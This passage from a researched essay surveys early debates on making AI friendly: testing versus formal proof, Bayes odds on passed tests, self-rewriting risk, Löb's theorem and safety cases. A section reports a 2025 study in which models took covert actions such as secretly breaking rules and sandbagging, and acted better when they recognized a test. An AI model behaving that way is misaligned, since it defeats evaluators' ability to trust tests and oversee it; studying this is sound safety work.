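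Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not an algorithm, and that many algorithms could solve the problem, including some that nobody has invented. He counted evolution as an example, because survival and reproduction reinforce mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce theories. He believed that human brains also work by reinforcement, using complex algorithms that nobody yet understood. Showing that one kind of neural network fails therefore didn't refute him.

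Both complaints are justified. The tank story, even if true, shows only that a learner can pick up the wrong rule, not that every learner will. Yudkowsky added that the number of ways to sort a set of possible pictures is exponentially vast, but a learning algorithm doesn't choose among them at random. To justify being nearly certain of failure, he would need to show that nearly all the rules a good learner is likely to pick are wrong, and his examples don't show how likely a learner is to pick any particular rule.

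Hibbard's definition has the opposite weakness. If reinforcement learning covers evolution, science and the human brain, saying that it can produce a friendly AI rules out very little. To be nearly certain that it *will* produce one, a person has to specify the algorithm and the rewards. Hibbard didn't claim near certainty. By 15 June he said only that his newer ideas were "more likely" to produce a friendly AI, and that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper.

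### Raising a young AGI

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave a more detailed plan for teaching AGIs in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Several of their nine ways concern education and experiment, and they illustrated them with OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. They doubted that any method could guarantee friendliness, but hoped to make new AGIs "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly. This is much weaker than most of the confident claims in this debate.

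OpenCog was then controlling characters in video games. Goertzel and his coauthor Joel Pitt planned to have human players teach these characters in a shared virtual world. A character would talk and act with its teacher, and watch how the teacher rewarded or scolded other people and other AIs. Teachers were to follow their own principles in front of the AI, explain their praise and blame, and suit their lessons to its stage of development, since a lecture on the nature of justice won't help an AI that hasn't yet learned to share.

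Teaching with explanations is better than showing the AI fifteen labeled pictures, because an explanation identifies which features of the case mattered. The plan was also to teach the AI separately in each game world and each robot body until it had enough varied experience to work out what the lessons had in common. Variety rules out wrong rules. If the training pictures include tanks in sunshine, for example, a network can't recognize them by detecting clouds.

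Still, the plan has the problem that Yudkowsky raised with Hibbard. OpenCog's goals would initially lean toward seeking the teacher's approval, and an AI that wants approval behaves much like an AI that wants to be good as long as the teacher can see its actions and is hard to fool. Goertzel and Pitt made a similar point about people. It is hard to predict, they wrote, how greater intelligence would affect a human-like system of ethics and motives, and a human who could outwit everyone else might discard ethical behavior in favor of personal wants. They used this to argue against copying human motivation, but it also applies to other minds that learned their ethics among equals.

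They wanted theory and experiment to develop together. Ideally, AGI would advance slowly enough for researchers to re-examine their ideas against new data at each stage and revise their designs. They also recommended that the early stages of self-improvement happen relatively slowly, with a lot of human involvement. They thought serious AGI work should start soon, because the same ideas would take longer to develop on 2012 computers than on 2022 computers, giving ethical theory more time to keep up.

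They acknowledged that it was an open question whether there would be time for any of this. In a hard takeoff, any useful lessons would have to be learned before the takeoff began.

Nobody had results from such an education. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel estimated in January 2012 that the OpenCog design was about half implemented. He expected the finished program to be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that would need teaching as much as programming. The existing agents had top-level goals such as maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

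In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He acknowledged that he could fully argue only that this was plausible. He thought that SIAI's intuitions also went beyond what it could argue for.

### Plans without feedback

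Holden Karnofsky criticized SIAI for relying too little on experiment. In his hypothetical case, SIAI has built an AGI and has a formal argument that the AGI's goals are friendly. SIAI believes the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. Karnofsky thought that if SIAI then switched the AGI on and let it reshape the world, there was a more than 90% chance that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

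He admitted that he had no tight argument for this. His main intuition was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops", meaning chances to see how a plan is going and change it. Software companies, for example, find many of their mistakes after release and then correct them. SIAI would be making the world's largest bet on a complex theory without having run an experiment on it.

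A LessWrong member posted the passage for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*. One commenter answered that nobody had ever said not to test, and that not testing would obviously be stupid. Another thought the first self-improving AGI would probably follow several generations of AIs that don't improve themselves but are much better than people at finding proofs. In this commenter's view, that would reduce the risk but not remove it.

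So these commenters, at least, agreed on the value of testing. It is harder to tell whether a test on a weak system is good evidence about a strong one. Shipbuilders can learn a lot from pulling a small model through a tank of water because they know how drag changes with size and can correct for it, but nobody had a similar rule for how an AI's motives change with its abilities. Yudkowsky's point about timing, which he made to Hibbard six years before Karnofsky wrote, was that the small-scale test may not include the most important cases.

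One of Karnofsky's own examples shows the same limit. He worried that an AGI might have a flawed model of the world, and that the flaw might not emerge until the AGI had substantially changed its environment. Tests before release would miss that flaw, just as a written proof would. Feedback protects people only from mistakes that appear while they can still do something about them. The need for feedback is therefore a strong reason not to switch on an untested AGI, but a much weaker reason to trust one that has passed its tests.

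### What a passed test is worth

Call a system good if it will behave well after its release, and bad if it won't. Passing a test makes a system more likely to be good only if good systems pass more often than bad ones do. If both kinds pass equally often, a pass means nothing, however long and expensive the test. The size of the effect depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. In the form of Bayes' theorem that uses odds:

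odds of good after a pass = odds of good before × (pass rate of good systems ÷ pass rate of bad systems)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of 1,000 systems are good and that good systems always pass a test. If bad systems pass 5% of the time, 25 of them pass along with the 500 good ones, so a system that passes has about a 95% chance of being good. If bad systems pass 90% of the time, 450 of them pass, and the chance is 500 in 950, or about 53%, which is less than three percentage points above the 50% chance before the test.

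People who start out more pessimistic end up lower, though the same evidence moves them in the same direction.

| Chance of good before the test | After a pass, if bad systems pass 5% of the time | After a pass, if bad systems pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 53% |
| 10% | 69% | 11% |

A system that is bad under the definition above can pass an honest and careful test for several reasons. It may be too weak to do the harmful thing, or it may have learned a wrong rule that happens to agree with the right one on every test case. It may realize that somebody is testing it. It may also have good motives on the day of the test and lose them later, as Goertzel feared might happen over many generations of self-replicating AIs.

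Running more tests helps only if they are different enough. If each of ten tests independently let through 90% of bad systems, about 35% of bad systems would pass all ten, and passing them all would raise 50% confidence that a system is good to about 74%. But if bad systems pass because they are too weak to do any harm, those that pass the first test will pass the other nine as well, and confidence will stay at the 53% reached after the first test.

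To raise confidence that a system is good from 50% to 99.99%, a tester would need a test that bad systems pass no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 bad systems, even if none of them passed. Those systems would also have to be bad in the same ways as the one the tester is worried about. In 2012 there were no AGIs, good or bad, to test.

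Failed tests are more informative than passed ones. If good systems almost never fail a test, a failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, even when a pass would have meant little.

### Tests on real systems

Developers now train and test AI systems on a larger scale than anyone could during the early debates, and at least one study bears directly on how often bad systems pass tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to consult written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across a wide range of tests unlike the training situations, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

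The researchers couldn't rule out that the models' awareness of being tested, rather than the teaching, caused part of this improvement. In an experimental training run, the models became more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness affected behavior, because models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being in a test than when they weren't.

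Test recognition is a different problem from the one Yudkowsky described in 2006, in which the young AI behaves well because it can't yet do the harmful thing. A model that recognizes tests can already have that ability and still pass. Greater ability reduces Yudkowsky's problem, since a more capable model can show more of what it would do, but it may also help the model recognize tests. The 0.4% figure is good evidence about behavior in tests, but its value as evidence about behavior elsewhere depends on how closely the tests resemble ordinary use from the model's point of view.

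Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model doesn't reliably stay within the limits set for it, and the developer cancels the release. The feedback loop has worked as Karnofsky would have wanted, because the developer found the problem while it could still change its plans. But the cancellation gives little reason for confidence in the models the developer does release, because such confidence depends on how often a bad model would pass the same tests.

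## Confidence from proof

Some people in the early debates thought that no amount of testing could justify confidence in an AI that rewrites its own code. They wanted a proof, because each change such an AI makes carries a small risk, and those risks add up over many changes.

### A million rewrites

A program that learns to recognize faces adjusts numbers inside a procedure that stays the same. A self-modifying AI can change the procedure too, including the part that chooses the next change. At the 2013 meeting on MIRI's strategy recorded by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky called each such change "a potentially critical failure", since an error could distort the system's purpose from then on. MIRI points out in an overview of the problem that an AI may need to make a million code changes in a row without a single catastrophe.

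If each of n rewrites has an independent probability p of ruining the system, the chance that it survives them all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million risk of going wrong, the chance that a million rewrites all go right is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37%. An engineer might be happy with a one-in-a-million risk for a single change, but over a million changes the system will probably go wrong.

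| Risk at each rewrite | Chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites | Chance of surviving 1,000,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 99.99999% | 99.99% |

Anyone who wants to be 99.99% sure of a system that will rewrite itself a million times therefore needs the risk of failure at each rewrite to be about 1 in 10 billion. If establishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, establishing this one would take about 30 billion.

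The results are bleak partly because the formula leaves out repair. If the AI or its makers catch and reverse 99% of the bad rewrites in time, a risk of 1 in a million per rewrite falls to 1 in 100 million, and the chance of surviving a million rewrites rises from 37% to 99%. The formula also keeps p constant, although an AI that gets better at programming might make fewer mistakes. If the first rewrite had a 1% chance of ruining the system and each later one had half the risk of the one before, the system would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of rewrites.

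The assumption of independence matters even more. It made Loosemore's thousand constraints look safer than they were, but it makes repeated rewriting look more dangerous. Suppose an AI checks every rewrite by the same method, which has a 99% chance of being sound and, if sound, lets no harmful change through. The chance of survival is then at least 99%, whether the AI rewrites itself once or a million times.

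Supporters of proof wanted an AI to accept only the rewrites that it could prove harmless. The number of rewrites would then no longer matter, and safety would depend on whether the method was sound and "harmless" was defined correctly. The formula doesn't show that an AI without a proof would fail, because nobody could measure p or tell how many errors an AI would repair.

### From an ideal to a demand

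In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treated proof more as a fantasy than as a requirement. Yudkowsky began by imagining perfect software, which is perfectly reliable and whose designers know that it is, for reasons they can easily explain to non-programmers. It also takes only twenty lines of code and runs on an unreliable 286, a processor that was long obsolete. He then turned to design and discussed safeguards including layered mistake detection and a "controlled ascent", which the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI* describes as a delay in which the AI holds off on a hard takeoff while its programmers catch up.

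By 2005 Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be an invariant that a system provably keeps. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Hibbard criticized in June 2006, gives an engineering precedent. In a draft dated 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) compared an AI that might make a mistake while modifying itself to chip designers. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. They guide the proof, and a machine verifies it.

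Yudkowsky argued that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. In ordinary reasoning, by contrast, a chain of ten billion steps would almost certainly contain a mistake, even if each step had only a one-in-a-billion chance of error. No person could reliably check a proof that long by eye, and computers in 2006 couldn't design and prove a whole chip on their own. He suggested that a true AI might be inventive enough to design large changes and reliable enough to verify them, and so might keep its goals through a great many rewrites.

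A machine-checked proof is only as reliable as the checker, but the checker can be a fairly small program that many people inspect, which again replaces billions of risks with one. The larger weakness of the comparison is that chip designers know what they want the chip to do. Yudkowsky himself said in 2013 that comparisons with chips and space probes were useful for people who hadn't yet understood how much work verification takes, and that a self-modifying AI was harder.

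Michael Wilson, who had called Loosemore's proposed experiments unsafe, explained his preference for proof in a post to the Singularity list. He was answering Matt Mahoney, who had pointed out that every AI in a chain of successors has to get the next one right. Wilson described a hybrid theory that would use provable constraints to narrow the range of possible behaviors, and then a probability calculation, perhaps with experimental evidence, to show that the AI would very likely stay friendly. He worried mainly that any nontrivial uncertainty would compound with each self-modification and soon make the theory useless. He also thought that people are very prone to serious mistakes in judging probabilities, even when they use formal probability theory.

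Wilson accepted that people might have to fall back on probabilities if a complete proof was impossibly difficult. He wrote that seed AI was "inherently risky", so one could only compare levels of risk. But he preferred provable Friendliness if it was available, implemented "with many layers of redundancy just to be sure". Such redundancy is useful only if a proof can leave some risk, for instance because it might be about the wrong thing.

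By 2014 the demand for proof had appeared in an academic journal. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged scientists to develop systems that have human-friendly values and "provably retain" them, "even under recursive self-improvement".

### What the proof would cover

To verify a program, engineers prove that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. The proof covers every situation that their model of the program's surroundings allows. They might prove, for example, that an elevator's doors never open between floors. If a sensor sticks, the doors may still open onto the shaft, because the proof relied on a model in which the sensor works. The specification may also be inadequate. If the elevator stops between floors during a fire, keeping the doors shut meets the specification but traps the people inside.

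Both gaps are much wider for a Friendly AI, because its specification has to capture what is good for humanity and its surroundings include everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's example of the reward counter shows that he had seen the specification problem by 2005.

These doubts limit how much confidence a proof can justify. Suppose a proof is flawless, but there is a 10% chance that its specification is wrong and a 10% chance that its model of the world is wrong. In the worst case these errors never coincide, and the proof justifies only 80% confidence in a good outcome. The true chance may be higher, since a system with a flawed specification might behave well by luck, but checking the proof again won't justify more confidence.

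In its overview, MIRI tries to narrow the gap by proving less. Inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue can't show that it will beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that Deep Blue searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Likewise, people might be able to guarantee an AI's motivations, including how it rewrites itself, without proving that any particular plan will work. If a plan fails, the AI can learn from the failure and try again. A proof about the AI's code needs little information about the outside world, because computer chips run code almost perfectly deterministically.

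Proof helps more with keeping a goal than with choosing one. The goal "win at chess" refers only to positions on a board, which a programmer can define exactly. But an AI motivated to help people has to identify them and tell what helps them, and a proof about its code doesn't show that it does this correctly.

The LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* raises a more practical doubt. Researchers had scaled down AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, into toy systems that ran. A working AGI based on SIAI's future theories would likewise have to depart far from the mathematics, so the proof would not apply to the program being run. The post adds that the proof might be wrong, since Yudkowsky's own work treats mathematical beliefs as uncertain.

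### Whether anyone could prove it

Goertzel complained in 2010 that people who asked for a "provably" safe AGI rarely explained the word. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions, so he suggested that "provably safe" might mean that the AGI's safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that some responsible party, such as the overwhelming majority of scientists or SIAI, considers reasonable. On this reading, anyone who relies on the proof also relies on the judgment of whoever approved the assumptions.

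In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt listed several obstacles to a proof of Friendliness. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, although moral philosophers had long struggled to formalize human morality. If it depended on the physical environment, somebody would have to formalize that too, without a complete and consistent theory of physics. They wrote that they would love to be wrong, but they found it implausible that anyone could be very certain about the behavior of beings far more intelligent than people. The Deep Blue example is a partial answer, because a weak player who can't predict a strong player's moves can still be confident that the strong player is trying to win.

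Goertzel was open to theorems. In March 2010 he had posted *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, which presents a design meant to let an AGI improve itself radically while keeping its goals. He hadn't yet proved that the design would work, and did not consider it a final solution. Even a complete proof would have shown only that the AGI would keep its goals, and somebody would still have had to give it friendly ones.

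Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, went further in 2006 and sketched an argument that nobody could prove a powerful AI friendly. About ten years later, Artir, in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, recalled the sketch and said that in the end it wasn't solid. A commenter on Artir's post summarized the idea like this: to prove that an AI is both powerful and safe, one must prove that it is powerful, and this is impossible for reasons related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. (Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.)

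In a related paper, *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) showed that the analysis of prediction algorithms runs into Gödel incompleteness beyond a moderate level of complexity, and concluded that mathematics has limited power to analyze intelligent systems in general. Legg later wrote in his thesis, in a passage Artir quoted, that very powerful prediction algorithms exist but are necessarily complex, and that mathematical analysis can't be used to discover them.

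The commenter had a good reply to the argument about friendliness. Researchers can assume that an AI is powerful, without proving it, and try to prove that it would then be safe. The commenter pointed to work by MIRI on idealized agents that can read each other's source code and provably cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. Artir answered that there was still a big gap between simple agents in simple games and a full AGI.

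Arguments like Legg's also face the objection that a limit on what can be proved about all programs need not apply to a particular one. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, shows that no procedure can decide an interesting property of behavior for every possible program. Other researchers later used such results to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, that engineers study particular programs, and that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

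So these theorems don't justify confidence that provable Friendliness is impossible. They give even less support to a prediction that AGI will be unfriendly, since a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it. But the reply about particular programs is most useful when somebody wrote the program with a proof in mind, and a powerful AI may not be written that way.

### Trusting a successor

A different obstacle appears when an AI has to approve its own replacement. Suppose an AI acts only after proving that an action is safe, and is considering whether to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it isn't intelligent enough to predict them. It could instead try to reason that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its actions will therefore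 be safe.

The AI can't establish that everything its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system capable of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An AI therefore can't give blanket approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if the change between them is trivial. It can approve one that uses a weaker proof system, but each successor would then have to use a weaker system than the one before, and after enough generations the system would be too weak to prove anything useful.

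MIRI's researchers tried to get around this problem. At the 2013 meeting, Luke Muehlhauser said that Paul Christiano was still developing a "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of a workshop in November 2012. This approach lets a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs, which avoids some of the contradictions that arise when a system tries to define truth for itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a later MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, includes "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it can't predict in detail. The agenda also has a section on designs that tolerate errors, so even MIRI was not relying entirely on getting everything right in advance.

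Despite Löb's theorem, people can prove something about one particular rewrite, because they can use a stronger formal system than the AI does. This works as long as they can check rewrites as fast as the AI makes them. In a hard takeoff, the situation for which people most wanted a proof, they could not, and the AI would have to approve its successors by itself.

### Estimating the risk instead

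In the 2015 version of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book first released in 2014, Bill Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his affiliations, but he thought it might be impossible ever to prove that an AI above the human level was ethical (Hibbard, 2015). Any AI learns about the world from limited observations, with limited computing power, and has to start from somewhat arbitrary assumptions about which worlds are likely. What it proves about the world can therefore be true only with some probability. He argued that people can't even be certain about the AI's internal states, because those states are physical and nobody has settled the laws of physics.

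He also doubted that logical rules would help. The rule "Do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed" may be impossible to obey, for instance when the only way to save someone from a hitman is to kill the hitman. If the rule is instead to minimize deaths, the AI has to find the best available action, and a real machine can only approximate that. He argued that one of his own designs would keep its goals, but his argument assumed an agent that actually maximizes expected value, which no real agent can do.

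Hibbard proposed to estimate the probability of failure and make it as small as possible. His AI would first learn models of the world and of human values without acting on them. Its makers would estimate the errors in both, and would switch on the acting part only when they were confident enough. He wanted to test designs in simulations first, even those with a purported proof. His proposal combined eight separate devices, and he wrote that something so complex probably contained errors.

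This is more honest about the world than a claim of certainty, but the repeated-risk formula still applies. Hibbard's AI could make its own program more efficient, and when a full proof took too much computation, it would test the new algorithm on sample inputs until the chance of error fell below a preset threshold. If that threshold is one in a million and every error is fatal, a million such improvements leave a 37% chance of survival. Most errors in a faster sorting routine wouldn't be fatal, but to claim very high confidence, Hibbard would need to know how many are, and his estimates depend on the same imperfect model of the world that he is worried about.

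The two camps were closer than they sound. At the 2013 meeting Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, said he had the impression that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted such guarantees for what they actually cover. He would trust a thousand draws from a barrel to predict the next draw, provided that it really came from the same barrel. Ten thousand trials in simulation followed by one in the real world don't meet that condition, he argued. He would happily accept a 99.999% guarantee, but he didn't believe that statistical testing could reach even 90%.

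He added that anyone who could justify 90% confidence in such a complex system could probably raise it to 99.99999% with a bit more effort. That holds only if effort can remove the remaining doubt. More trials reduce uncertainty about the next draw from the barrel, but they don't reduce a 10% chance that the specification is wrong.

### Guaranteed safe AI and safety cases

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) renewed the demand for proof, with more ambitious tools. *Provably safe systems* argued that people should build AGIs that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and that only this path guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expected it to become feasible soon because advanced AI could do much of the work of constructing proofs and finding out how trained systems operate inside. Even if no other path gives a guarantee, an AI built without one could still turn out well.

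*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes the idea more precise. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on the model, in line with Goertzel's point about assumptions. The model doesn't have to be complete, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A model for a self-driving car could let any pedestrian step into the road at any moment. A car that is safe in that model is also safe around real pedestrians, who are more predictable, but it may be too cautious to drive at all.

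Critics doubt that anyone can model people and societies well enough for such a guarantee to mean much. Research on the world models that AI systems already use for planning gives this doubt some support. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model is safe to rely on, because errors in what it observes, remembers or learns from feedback can spread into decisions and persist through updates.

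In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson suggests probabilistic proofs, which accept a very small chance of error instead of requiring certainty, as the basic method for establishing safety. In a typical interactive proof, a checker asks random questions over several independent rounds. A false claim passes each round with a probability of at most one half, so it passes 20 rounds less than one time in a million. But the method requires a mathematically precise claim, and nobody has stated "this AGI is safe" that precisely.

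*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proving a safety property of the software around the AI, rather than of the AI itself, so that the property holds whatever action the AI chooses.

Proofs of this limited kind can be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent can't send data out of a test environment. The case might combine a proof that the containment software blocks every unauthorized message, tests of the network hardware, and records of who can change the settings. Muehlhauser described something similar in 2013 when he compared Friendly AI to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test other parts statistically, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays damage a component. Steinhardt objected that space is an unusually easy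 environment because "there's not that much stuff".

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models, can continue. Such a case has to cover a model that doesn't fully exist yet. Tests of earlier versions are weak evidence about that model, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about the barrel. A proof about the containment software can still hold after the model changes, as long as the software and the assumptions about its surroundings stay the same. Somebody must also decide whether those assumptions are reasonable, and if the developer decides alone, that is the answer Goertzel worried about when he raised the question of the responsible party.

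## Probabilities stated without a calculation

Someone without a proof that an AI will be friendly can still try to estimate how likely it is, and plan around the estimate. Goertzel suggested such a plan on the SL4 list in January 2004. He thought that an AI with, say, a 20% or a 1% chance of being Friendly might be significantly easier to engineer than one with a 99.99% chance. If so, he told Yudkowsky, it would make sense to disperse AIs widely through space, as he had already proposed there. Presumably some of them would turn out well.

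Yudkowsky replied on 8 January with six objections to the proposal, which he called "yet another excuse for not knowing how to build a Friendly AI". He doubted that an AI with low odds of success would be easier to build, or that its maker could calculate those odds. He thought the maker would instead misuse the principle of indifference to make up a number, and that such numbers are badly calibrated. He also objected that a degree of belief is not a frequency, and that copies of one AI don't have independent chances of success.

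### A one percent chance of an engine

Yudkowsky wrote that "to get a 1% chance you must solve 99% of the problem". He compared Goertzel's idea to building a machine with a 1% chance of being an internal combustion engine, since people who bolt together parts they don't understand do not get a working engine even one time in a hundred.

How much the comparison with an engine proves depends on how rare friendly designs are. A random guess has a 1% chance of opening a lock with a two-digit code, but a 1 in 10 billion chance with a ten-digit code. Yudkowsky believed that friendly designs are extremely rare among possible designs. Goertzel had much more hope for an AI that people raised well, so he had no reason to accept the comparison.

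A team might also arrive at a 1% chance by finishing a complete design based on a theory it thinks is probably wrong. Yudkowsky would be right that most of the work was done, but Goertzel could also be right, because he claimed only that 99.99% might be much harder to reach. Similarly, engineers could build rockets that usually reached orbit by the 1960s, and they have been working on the last few percent of reliability ever since.

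### Twenty tries

Suppose people send out twenty AIs, each with an independent 20% chance of being friendly. The chance that none is friendly is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so the chance that at least one is friendly is about 98.8%.

Yudkowsky made fun of this sum with a story about a man who buys a lottery ticket. The man wants to believe he will win but fears being wrong, and he describes this feeling as a 20% probability. He puts the ticket under a hat, which he will lift after the draw. If the ticket hasn't won, he will put the hat back and lift it again. He calculates that doing this twenty times gives him a 99% chance of winning.

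If twenty AIs share a design that has a 20% chance of working, there is a 20% chance that all of them are friendly and an 80% chance that none are. Releasing more copies doesn't change these odds.

The man has confused a credence with a frequency. His 20% describes how sure he feels about a single ticket, so he can't multiply it as if each look were a new draw. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who has weighed the evidence and is 95% sure that 2 + 2 = 4, but who doesn't think it is true only 19 times out of 20.

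Real copies might fall between these cases. AIs with the same design could have different teachers and experiences, so some might turn out friendly and others not, and their makers might have little idea how many of each to expect. One way to represent this uncertainty is a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution over the unknown success rate. Its mean is 20%, but more than half of its probability is on rates below 10%.

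The first AI then has a 20% chance of being friendly. If it fails, that is evidence that the success rate is low, so the chance for the second falls to 10%. If the second fails too, the chance for the third is about 6.7%. In general, if all the earlier ones have failed, the chance for the nth AI is 20% divided by n. The chance that all twenty fail is therefore

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.933 × … × 0.99 ≈ 0.47

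and the chance that at least one is friendly is about 53%.

| Assumption | At least one friendly, 1 AI | 20 AIs | 1 million AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances of 20% | 20% | 98.8% | effectively 100% |
| Unknown success rate, Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 20% | 53% | 95% |
| One shared design that works or doesn't | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If each AI has an independent 20% chance of success, it takes 21 AIs to reach a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If the makers are unsure of the success rate in this way, it takes nearly 5 billion, even though they would still give the first AI a 20% chance.

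The choice between these assumptions depends on why an AI would fail. In another SL4 message, in May 2004, Yudkowsky described a culture that relies on human runners to carry messages. Sending several runners protects against problems that affect one runner at a time, such as a bad knee or a heart attack, but it doesn't help if they all carry the same wrong message. He thought that getting a mind to compute morality was the same challenge whether one regarded the system as one mind or many. A wrong theory of Friendliness would cause all the minds built on it to fail together.

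Goertzel could have improved the plan by dispersing AIs built by different teams on different theories. Their chances would be closer to independent, though the teams might still share some mistakes.

The 98.8% is only the chance that at least one of the 20 AIs is friendly. On average, 16 of the 20 would be unfriendly, and if the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 are friendly is about 1 in 100 trillion. If one unfriendly AI can destroy everything within its reach, sending out more AIs makes things worse unless distance or a friendly AI protects people from the unfriendly ones.

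Six weeks later, in the essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) considered what might follow a "Transcension", by which he meant a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by technology. He suggested that mind and reality might settle into the same basic state afterwards, whatever people did now. That would also undermine the plan, because dispersing the AIs would not produce different outcomes. Alternatively, people's choices might matter, or the change might carry humanity into a domain that other minds already occupied. He wrote that he had "no idea how to assess the probabilities" of these options.

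### Calculating the odds of a shuttle flight

Yudkowsky considered a hypothetical AI with a 1% chance of being Friendly. He thought that calculating this figure, even to within a factor of ten, would take far more skill than building an AI with a 99.99% chance. An observer who got it right "would have to be a god", because they would need to know exactly what counts as success and how it depends on every variable in a badly assembled program.

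His evidence was the space shuttle. NASA had designed it and flown it successfully many times, but he called NASA's attempt to calculate its probability of failure laughable. In 1986, after the loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

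NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two shuttles, or about one per 68 missions. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the risk on each flight had been 1 in 100,000, and about 39% if it had been 1 in 100.

Yudkowsky was right that an organization can build a machine and badly misjudge its risk. But the engineers' figure was close to the later record, even though their knowledge was incomplete. People can often estimate a risk without fully understanding its causes. Surgeons, for example, can estimate how many patients will die in an operation from how many have died in similar ones, even though they can't calculate it from biology.

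Those estimates depend on experience, and the engineers could draw on earlier rockets and the shuttle's own problems. Nobody had experience with any AGI in 2004. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore weak when applied to complicated machines in general, but much stronger when applied to the first machine of an entirely new kind.

### "Either I win or I don't"

Yudkowsky suspected that an AI's maker wouldn't know whether the AI would be friendly, and would turn to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. He illustrated this with a story from the start of Australia's national lottery, in which a television crew asked a man in the street about his chances and he answered, "50/50, either I win or I don't."

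The principle works for a fair die, because nothing distinguishes one face from another. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, it gives each ticket a chance of one in a million. The man instead applied it to winning and losing, though only one of the million tickets would make him win. In Yudkowsky's terms, he was indifferent between "surface outcomes" rather than "elementary interchangeable events".

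Someone who assigns equal probability to each possible kind of AI can get almost any answer, depending on how they divide the possibilities. If the possibilities are friendly and unfriendly, the chance of a friendly AI is 50%. If they are friendly, indifferent and hostile, it is 33%. Adding "friendly at first but indifferent later" lowers it to 25%, although nobody has learned anything about the AI. Using this method properly would require possibilities that there is reason to consider equally likely, like the tickets in a lottery.

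Goertzel offered 20% and 1% as examples, and his argument needed only a large difference in difficulty between low odds and high ones, so he had not made the Australian's mistake. The lottery story is a good warning about where a number might come from, but it doesn't show that Goertzel's numbers came from the same place.

Some pessimists argue that most possible minds don't care about humans, so an AGI probably won't either. They treat an AGI as a random draw from all possible minds, but neither programmers nor learning algorithms produce minds at random.

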